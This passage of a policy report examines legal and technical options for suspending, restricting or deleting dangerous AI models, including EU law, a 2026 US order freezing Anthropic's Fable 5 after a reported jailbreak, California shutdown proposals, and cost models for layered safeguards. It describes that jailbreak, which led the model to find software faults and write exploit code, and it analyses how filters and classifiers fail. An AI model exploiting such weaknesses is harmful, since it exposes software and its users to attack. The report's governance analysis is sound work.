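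Unlike Anthropic's current policy, this commitment has no exception for a developer whose competitors are going ahead. However, the signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the Code's requirements, and makes the first judgement. The AI Office can examine that judgement, but usually only afterwards.

### Can a European authority order a model destroyed?

Article 93 does not mention destruction, but destruction is an option under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product safety and market surveillance. This regulation, which the AI Act applies to AI systems, lets national authorities require "appropriate and proportionate" corrective action when a product is dangerous or breaks the rules. Possible actions include bringing the product into compliance, withdrawing or recalling it, and "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable".

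An authority can in principle order the destruction of an AI system, but it is much less clear whether the order would cover the model inside it. Suppose a company sells a medical chatbot built on another company's model. Destroying the chatbot would mean deleting its software and perhaps the seller's copy of the weights, but the other company would keep the model and go on supplying it to everyone else.

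The power might reach further when one company makes both the model and the system, though no court has settled this. The AI Act gives the AI Office the powers of a market-surveillance authority over such systems, and a lawyer could argue that the weights are part of the product. But the company could answer that switching the product off also makes it "inoperable", and proportionality would favour that milder measure unless the company could not keep the weights safe.

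Data-protection law gives regulators a more explicit route. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 at the Irish regulator's request. The opinion covers, among other questions, what should happen to a model that its developer unlawfully trained on personal data.

According to the Board, a regulator can impose a fine, temporarily limit the processing of the data, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully. If partial erasure is not possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, depending on the facts and on whether the order is proportionate.

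The Board's approach comes closer to a sequence than Article 93 does, because it reserves full erasure for cases in which partial erasure won't work. But it does not require a regulator to try a fine or a temporary limit first. Each measure must be appropriate, necessary and proportionate in the circumstances. The regulator may also consider how the developer could repair the breach, such as by retraining the model. If the developer can train a lawful replacement, erasing the old model may be more acceptable, or the regulator may accept the developer's own remedy without issuing an order.

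Like the FTC orders, the opinion concerns how a company made a model. The Board adds that if a model is anonymous, meaning that nobody is reasonably likely to get personal data out of it, EU privacy law does not apply to its later use. Such a model could still give effective instructions for a cyberattack.

If the developer of Alder, the imaginary model with dangerous biological abilities, trained it lawfully on published virology papers, a privacy regulator would have no grounds to order its erasure. Under Article 93, the Commission could ask the developer to restrict or withdraw Alder, but not to delete the weights.

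### The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

American officials had no comparable list of measures in June 2026. An executive order President Trump signed that month provided no way to stop a release. The Commerce Department instead used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Under these rules, giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export.

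On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, it received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

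Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*, describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

Research by Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, reportedly triggered the order. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software faults. They told Anthropic first. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then discussed the matter with US officials on the day of the order, though he reportedly raised concerns about leading models in general.

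Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had received only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its faults. It said other public models could find the same minor faults without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

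Later tests by Anthropic supported most of this account but revealed that the incident was slightly more serious, because in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a fault. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight other models it tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is correct, the shutdown removed very little risk from this technique, because an attacker could use another model. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, however, and had a strong interest in the result.

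### Arguments over the order

Critics objected to both the choice of measure and the way the government imposed it. Helen Toner, who directs a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose. She noted that it kept allied governments from using the models for cyberdefence just when they needed to. The European Commission, which had recently gained access to them, had to work out what the order meant for Europeans.

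Security staff in the United States lost the models too. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that dozens of researchers and technology workers complained in an open letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Anthropic had given more than 150 organisations access to Mythos earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Josh Kamdjou, head of an email security company, told Bloomberg Government that he thought Mythos did not necessarily need restricting yet, but that a more capable model might.

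Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration had created a licensing system in practice, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Its author accepts that government may need to block dangerous models, but thinks that improvising the decision after release is the worst way to do it. Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute over military uses of AI, which made the government's motive harder to judge. The administration denied any connection, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly linked the episode to his own dispute with the company.

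Japan Today reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said a functioning administration would have asked for more tests or safeguards before release. However, one official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. By contrast, people close to the matter said that days before Fable 5 came out, agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved it.

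The government's defenders included the investor Marc Andreessen and the former White House adviser David Sacks. Officials justified the order on national security grounds, and one wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. A suspension is also easy to lift, whereas a successful attack on a hospital or power grid may do lasting harm. That is a good reason to act on incomplete evidence, particularly when a model is three days old and nobody knows how far a jailbreak extends. It does less to justify withholding the evidence from the only company that could fix the fault.

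European procedure would have differed most here. Under the AI Act, the Commission must give exact grounds for a measure and normally allow the provider at least ten working days to respond. It can shorten or skip that period in an emergency, so an equally sudden order is possible in Europe, but the Commission would have to explain the urgency.

### How access returned

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations, around 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

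In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

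Anthropic reported that it repaired the problem with a filter outside the model, and it described no change to the weights. Mythos 5 was back in use after two weeks, which is very little time to train a replacement, so the weights probably stayed intact throughout. If the government had ordered their deletion and been wrong about the jailbreak, Anthropic would have had to repeat a full training run.

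When the order was lifted, foreign nationals regained access to Fable 5, but it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). This fits Transformer's view that officials wanted to block everyone's access to the model and used the rule on foreigners to do so.

In the same month, the White House took a milder approach with OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved customers. OpenAI complied, but *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes its objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". A restriction agreed before launch disrupts customers less than a shutdown afterwards, but without a statute, a company can't tell in advance what officials will ask for.

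### Courts before or after a shutdown

In June, Anthropic said government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. It proposed such a process in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on 15 October. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the steps. Independent evaluators would pass their findings to the state's attorney general, who could go to court if a catastrophe seemed close. A judge could then halt a model's release, the company's own use of it or its further development.

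Anthropic's proposal to let California courts suspend AI models would cover internal use, which restrictions on customers don't affect. But Anthropic wants narrower steps for most problems, such as disabling one AI agent or cutting off one customer. It considers withdrawing a whole model sensible only in extreme situations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026).

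News reports differ on whether Anthropic opposes mandatory "kill switches", which would let a developer shut down an entire model. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reported that it does. Rozen's *Anthropic fait savoir au gouverneur de Californie que les tribunaux devraient pouvoir*, an updated version of the same Reuters story, gives the milder account that Anthropic warned such a requirement could give officials a false sense of security. Anthropic does agree that every leading developer should be able to shut its models down quickly.

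It also circulated a draft federal bill. Infobae, citing Politico, reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon findings, the June order would not have met that threshold. OpenAI sent Newsom its own letter on 20 October, which supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies but not court orders against risky models.

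California's administration went further in November, when its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommended that state officials be able to halt a model themselves if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that an order to halt a model would apply immediately, while a court reviewed it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Saxena writes in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the power is meant for cases where the developer cannot or will not contain the danger.

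The proposals differ mainly in when a judge becomes involved.

| Proposal | Who would stop the model | Role of the court |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's letter | A court, at the attorney general's request | Decides before the model stops |
| California's report | State officials | Reviews the order while it is in force |
| US Senate proposal of September 2026 | Federal government | Hears a challenge from the company |

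Going to court first protects a company from an order based on weak or political grounds, which is how Anthropic saw its own case. But even an emergency hearing takes time, and AI agents that have escaped a company's control can do damage within hours, so California's version suits that danger better. The risk of a mistaken order is tolerable if review really is quick, because a shutdown leaves the weights in place and officials can reverse it. Anthropic's version seems better suited to slower disputes, such as whether a developer may release a model whose safeguards look weak.

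None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. When Anthropic's letter became public in late October, federal lawmakers had not moved forward with the Senate proposal or the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July. In California, the report's recommendations also include independent testing and limits on using AI to build new AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to show they can shut their models down in an emergency.

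Newsom wanted the legislature to act before he left office. A legislative expert interviewed in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) thought this unlikely, since lawmakers would meet only briefly on 7 December and break until 4 January. Newsom therefore planned an executive order to let state agencies prepare for the new rules, but the order would not itself create a shutdown power. His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office on 4 January 2027 and has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026).

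## Should the most complete measure come first?

Neither companies nor governments have a settled order for these measures. Workplace safety puts removing a hazard first, and some researchers apply the same ranking to AI. Economists who study irreversible decisions have an argument for instead starting with a measure the developer can reverse, and learning more before doing anything final. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the safety ranking is mostly about which safeguard a developer should end up with, while the economic argument is about what to do when it discovers the problem.

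### Why factories remove hazards first

The standard ranking comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research agency. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* lists five ways to protect workers, in order of preference:

1. elimination, such as changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical
2. substitution, such as printing with plant-based ink instead of solvent-based ink
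3. engineering controls, such as ventilation or a barrier around a machine
4. administrative controls, such as training, rest breaks or limits on who may enter a dangerous area
5. personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators

The order reflects how much each step depends on people behaving well. Once a factory has stopped using the chemical, nobody has to remember precautions against it. A safety rule works only if workers follow it, and a respirator only if they wear it correctly every time. NIOSH adds that the bottom two steps take continual effort from workers and their supervisors.

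Good evidence supports this order in accident prevention. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, found that engineering controls, alone or combined with other measures, were more effective than other approaches. Measures aimed at individual workers had smaller effects.

The hierarchy is harder to apply to hospitals. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* describes the precautions that clinical teams chose after looking for hazards in their own work. Most would count as weak under the hierarchy, but the researchers doubt that this label predicts success. For example, the hierarchy treats all training as one weak category, although a lecture and a realistic group exercise are very different. A measure's rank is therefore a reasonable first guess about how well it will work, but the measure still needs to be tested.

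### The same steps for an AI model

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, apply a similar ranking from an international guide to safety standards. The guide puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. It assumes that a product's built-in properties will probably last, whereas guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. Ziosi and colleagues therefore put measures that act on the training data first. Changes to the model, such as unlearning and fine-tuning, come second, followed by filters and monitoring around the model, and finally help for others who have to defend themselves.

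NIOSH's five steps can also be matched to the measures for AI models, though the matches below are inferences and some are loose.

| Workplace step | Nearest AI measure | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Data filtering; weight deletion | Both remove useful abilities as well |
| Substitution | A successor trained on filtered data, or an older and weaker model | The substitute does less of what customers want |
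| Engineering controls | Refusal training; automatic filters on requests and answers | Anyone with the weights can get rid of them |
| Administrative controls | Usage rules, identity checks, vetted-user programmes | Attackers don't want to follow the rules |
| Protective equipment | Defences for possible victims, such as software updates and vaccines | The developer doesn't control them |

Unlearning would count as elimination if it removed the capability, but in most tests it has worked more like a guard against it. NIOSH treats limits on access as administrative controls, the fourth of its five steps. A classifier that checks every request also restricts access, but it is closer to an engineering control because it works whether or not the customer cooperates.

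Even a classifier depends on people inside the company. Someone has to update it, respond to its alerts and refuse requests to relax it, and someone else has to guard the weights. This dependence lasts as long as the model does, and it is the best reason to prefer removal. If a model has never learned virology, its developer doesn't have to rely on anyone to keep that knowledge from customers, and a thief who copies the weights still has to teach the model the subject.

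### Where the comparison fails

A print shop can change its ink and still print, but the hazard in an AI model is often also the useful product, since much of what a vaccine researcher wants is knowledge that could help an attacker. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers justify their claims of safety, treats elimination as the first line of defence but accepts that it may not always be possible for the most advanced models. It compares this to nuclear power, where some risk of a radioactive spill is inseparable from running the plant. When a hazard can't be eliminated, regulators, users and developers have to decide how much risk they will tolerate.

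AI also differs from a factory in that people may work hard to restore a dangerous capability, whereas no stranger will try to put back a solvent the factory has stopped buying. NIOSH says the most effective engineering controls prevent users from modifying or interfering with them. Refusal training largely meets that standard in a closed model but not in an open-weight one. Even filtering, which belongs at the top of the hierarchy, can fail against an attacker who supplies the missing text. The type of measure is therefore less informative than it would be in a factory, and a developer also has to ask who will try to undo the measure and what access they have.

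Ziosi and colleagues accept much of this. They regard durability as the main open problem with unlearning, because a fragile measure can give a company unjustified confidence and lead it to release a model too early. They add that filtering works much better on some capabilities than on others, so developers can't reliably choose measures by their expected effectiveness. Their paper doesn't cover security, so it leaves out the danger of theft, which is the main reason to delete a model.

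The hierarchy ranks removal first, but it also allows employers to use other measures sooner. NIOSH says that elimination and substitution may be cheapest while a process is still being designed, and can be the hardest steps to add to an existing one. Employers must provide protective equipment while they develop better controls. For example, a factory that discovers toxic fumes can hand out respirators that afternoon and replace the chemical the next year.

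The equivalent for AI is to restrict the dangerous model now and train its successor on filtered data. Supporters of removal can accept that sequence, but they reasonably worry that the company will stop after restricting the model, because the model is still earning money and the danger no longer seems urgent.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Developers often have to act on a suspicion that a model is dangerous, since a model can pass a test of biological knowledge without being able to help anyone make a weapon. The suspension of Fable 5 also followed a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, revealed little that users could not get from other models. If the alarm is false, a developer can lift an access restriction within minutes, but replacing a deleted model takes another training run.

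Access restrictions can also let defenders keep using knowledge that removal would take away from everyone. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and releasing each answer only to users with suitable verified credentials.

Economists have a more general argument for reversible measures. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that a decision-maker who ignores the chance to learn more will take irreversible steps too readily. The benefit of waiting for information before taking such a step is called option value, or quasi-option value in environmental economics.

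OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that an owner could clear for farming. The value of the farmland is known, but the value of the forest is not. If the forest turns out to be precious, keeping it yields 320 in total, while clearing it after a delay yields 140. If it turns out to be ordinary, keeping it yields only 60, and clearing it late still yields 140. An owner who waits can keep a precious forest and clear an ordinary one. Suppose, to add an invented figure, that the two outcomes are equally likely. Waiting is then worth

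0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 140 = 230

An owner who promised at the start to keep the forest forever would get 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 60 = 190. One who cleared it immediately could not use anything people learned about it later. The option value is how much more waiting is worth than the better of these two commitments.

Deleting a model is like clearing the forest, while switching it off and keeping the weights is like waiting. The comparison isn't exact, because a company can usually train a similar model again, so the main loss from deletion is the expense of another training run. But the OECD notes that environmental changes can also be partly reversible, since a cleared forest may grow back in a different form.

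The argument holds only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn. A company that restricts a model and then doesn't investigate it gets little of the benefit, because waiting helps only if it brings new information. Option value may also be small. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than correctly valuing the forests' ordinary benefits. For a dangerous model, a better estimate of the possible harm may likewise matter more than accounting for option value.

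### When waiting is the irreversible step

Option value can also favour acting early. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider a lake that pollution may damage beyond recovery. If the authorities control the pollution and later learn that the lake was safe, they can allow it again. If they do nothing and the trout die out, controlling the pollution afterwards may not bring them back. Fisher and Hanemann therefore compare how useful later information will be under each choice:

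option value of acting = value of later information if we act now − value of later information if we don't

If the result is positive, the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for acting now.

A developer who learns after a theft that the model was dangerous can't withdraw the stolen copy, so the discovery is of little use. This is a good reason not to leave a suspicious model where it is until the tests are finished. It doesn't by itself justify deleting the model, because encrypting the weights and moving them offline also makes a leak less likely, and the developer can reverse that. Deletion is better when the company can't secure the weights, which was also the condition for deletion in Anthropic's abandoned ladder of measures.

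Both lines of argument count against publishing the weights of a suspicious model. Gans (2024) studies how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain. Some harms are hard to assess until people use the technology, so slowing its introduction may only postpone learning about them. But Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his study, adds that this reasoning may not hold if nobody can reverse the introduction. A company can learn from customers who use its model through an API and then withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it may learn just as much but be able to do little about the harms it discovers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly recommends staged releases and API access because they leave more options if people misuse a model.

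Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also find in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. In their model, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

How long a developer can safely wait depends on how quickly it learns and how quickly things can go wrong. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) examines this trade-off for climate policy. Waiting can be best if knowledge improves quickly and the climate changes slowly, and early action is best if the reverse is true. It reports that, with realistic figures for the climate, the danger of irreversible change usually favors early action. There is no comparable calculation for AI models. A developer may need only days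 to find out whether a new filter blocks a known jailbreak, but months to find out whether a model helps novices in a laboratory.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the costs of late regulation often multiply, while those of early regulation usually just add up. Its example of early action is to require more guardrails when interim tests look worrying. Guardrails can be removed later, so a developer can act early without doing anything irreversible.

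Other companies also limit how long a restriction is useful. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the leading ones. If that is still roughly right, people will be able to download a similar model within a year, and the developer and its trusted users should spend that year preparing defences.

### The case against any fixed order

A developer can use several measures at once, an approach called defence in depth. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) sorts ways of controlling a model's capabilities into those that act on the data, on the training and on the finished system, and a developer can apply all three. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses defence in depth to organise its research agenda. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that current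 techniques have flaws but that layering them can give much stronger protection. A company that already trains its models to refuse and screens their answers gains more from asking which kind of protection is missing than which should have come first.

A single ranking also can't suit both closed and open-weight models. Classifiers belong near the top for closed models but at the bottom for open-weight ones, because users can run open-weight models without them.

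Measures that deal with different threats are hard to rank. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents and sorted 98 per cent of them by type, but many of the proposals didn't specify which risk they were meant to reduce. Without that information, nobody can say which of two measures removes more risk. A classifier protects against misuse by customers, while deletion protects against theft and misuse by later owners, so it makes little sense to ask which is more complete.

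*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), a paper on programming models such as OpenAI's early Codex, instead recommends a rule from safety engineering: developers should make the remaining risk "as low as reasonably practicable", weighing the safety each measure adds against its cost. Under this rule, the order of measures varies from case to case. Even *Hazard Prevention and Control*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, tells employers to choose the controls that are most feasible as well as most effective and permanent.

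The weakness of this rule is that the company that will bear the costs is usually the one estimating the costs and benefits. It can call an expensive measure impracticable more easily than it can ignore a written sequence. A fixed order may therefore be worth having even if it's sometimes wrong, particularly for decisions a company will make under pressure.

### Do the layers fail independently?

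The argument for layers also needs checking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If layer i misses an attack with probability mᵢ and the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets through all n of them is

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the protection from several layers depends on whether they fail independently. If ten layers each failed a tenth of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together one time in ten billion. If they always failed in the same circumstances, they would all fail one time in ten, and nine of the layers would add no protection.

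Even a little overlap in what two layers miss lets many more attacks through. Suppose each layer misses 10 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, 1 per cent of attacks get through both. If half of each layer's misses come from one trick that beats both, and the other misses are independent, about 5.3 per cent get through.

Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, such as training on human feedback, against seven conditions in which they might fail. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions would affect several techniques. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover data filtering, access restriction or deletion, but a similar check is easy to attempt for the measures in this report, using the evidence from earlier sections.

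| What goes wrong | Data filtering | Refusal training | Classifiers and account checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights | Still helps until the thief teaches the subject | Cheap to remove | Useless |
| A user supplies the missing text | Often fails | May still work | May still work |
| The developer overlooks a dangerous subject | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fail |
| The company lowers its standards | Lasts for the life of the model | Lasts until the next round of fine-tuning | Can go at once |

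The table suggests that filtering and classifiers make a good pair, because theft and missing text affect them differently. The third row is more worrying, because if the same team uses one list of dangerous subjects to filter the data, write the refusals and train the classifiers, every layer will have the same gaps as the list. Having a separate group write the list for one layer would be an easy way to make the layers more independent.

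The last row resembles a condition that Dung and Mai discuss, in which a company can't or won't accept the "safety tax", the money or performance it gives up for safety. A company under commercial pressure could relax its classifiers and admit more users in the same week, but putting filtered-out biology data back into a finished model would take longer. Measures that are slow to reverse therefore have an advantage under this condition, which the argument from option value leaves out.

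Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often. So a company that already has good classifiers may gain more safety by filtering the training data for its next model than by adding another classifier.

### A worked example

The order of the measures can depend on the stakes, as an example with invented figures shows. The developer of Alder, the imaginary model from earlier sections, thinks there is a 30% chance that a hazard is real. If it is, Alder will cause $10 million of harm a month for 12 months unless the developer acts. The expected harm from doing nothing is therefore 0.3 × $10 million × 12 = $36 million.

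Access restriction blocks 90 per cent of the harm immediately and costs 0.5 a month. Its expected cost is

(0.3 × 10 × 0.1 × 12) + (0.5 × 12) = 3.6 + 6 = 9.6

Retraining on filtered data takes six months and costs 15, and in this version the developer leaves Alder unrestricted in the meantime. The new model blocks 98 per cent of the harm and costs 1 a month. The four terms below are the harm during the wait, the retraining, the remaining harm and the running cost:

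(0.3 × 10 × 6) + 15 + (0.3 × 10 × 0.02 × 6) + (1 × 6) = 18 + 15 + 0.36 + 6 ≈ 39.4

The more complete measure leads to four times the total loss of restriction, and nearly half of that loss is harm done while the developer waits for it. Over these 12 months, it is slightly worse than doing nothing.

If restriction fails completely, the developer suffers all the harm (36) and still pays for the restriction (6), for a total cost of 42. Retraining is then cheaper, so it ranks above restriction. But restriction remains cheaper than retraining as long as it blocks at least about 7 per cent of the harm.

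Deletion ends the harm at once, but replacing Alder costs 80. Let H be the monthly harm if the hazard is real. Deletion is cheaper than a working restriction only if

0.36 × H + 6 > 80

which means that H must be more than about 206.

The developer can also restrict Alder while it trains the filtered replacement. At a monthly harm of 10, that costs about 26.2, more than restriction alone, but it does better when the stakes are higher. If restriction works, the cheapest choices are:

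| Monthly harm if the hazard is real | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 2 | Do nothing |
| About 2 to 125 | Restrict access for the whole year |
| 125 to about 259 | Restrict access, then switch to the filtered model |
| Above about 259 | Delete Alder |

So far the developer has learned nothing during the year. Suppose now that the monthly harm would be 300, so that the table recommends deletion, but that one month of testing would settle whether the hazard is real. The developer could restrict Alder for that month and delete it only if the tests confirm the danger:

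(0.3 × 300 × 0.1) + 0.5 + (0.3 × 80) = 9 + 0.5 + 24 = 33.5

The option value is the 46.5 that this saves compared with immediate deletion. If the tests took six months, waiting would cost 54 + 3 + 24 = 81, and the developer would do slightly better to delete Alder at once.

### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is theft. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each month that someone steals Alder's weights. The chance of theft over a year is then 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11.4 per cent. If a stolen copy of a dangerous model would do further harm worth L, restriction carries an additional expected harm of 0.3 × 0.114 × L, or about 0.034 L. At the original monthly harm of 10, deletion has a lower expected total loss than restriction once L exceeds roughly 2,100, or about 26 times the cost of replacing the model. A serious epidemic could do far more harm than that. For the worst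 biological risks, the choice may therefore depend more on how secure the weights are than on how well the filters work.

The example also adds the developer's spending on the measures to the harm, which falls mostly on the public. A company that counted only its own spending would take none of the measures, even in the cases where restriction saves the most.

The example's calculations leave out legitimate users and other developers' models. An access restriction does harm if it delays a hospital's security team, and so does data filtering if it leaves a model unable to help a vaccine researcher. If attackers can get the same help from another developer's model, each measure prevents less harm than the example assumes.

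The percentages are fixed here, but real ones would change as attackers share methods that work and developers repair their filters. The figure of 98 per cent for the filtered model is especially speculative, since nobody has published a test of filtering on a leading model. Average monthly harm also poorly describes a disaster that will probably never happen but could kill a great many people. Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcome would give up more for a complete measure than these sums suggest.

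According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore how to use safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk, accounting for how the controls work together and how secure the surrounding systems are. Until they succeed, anyone who does this calculation for a real model will have to guess most of the inputs.
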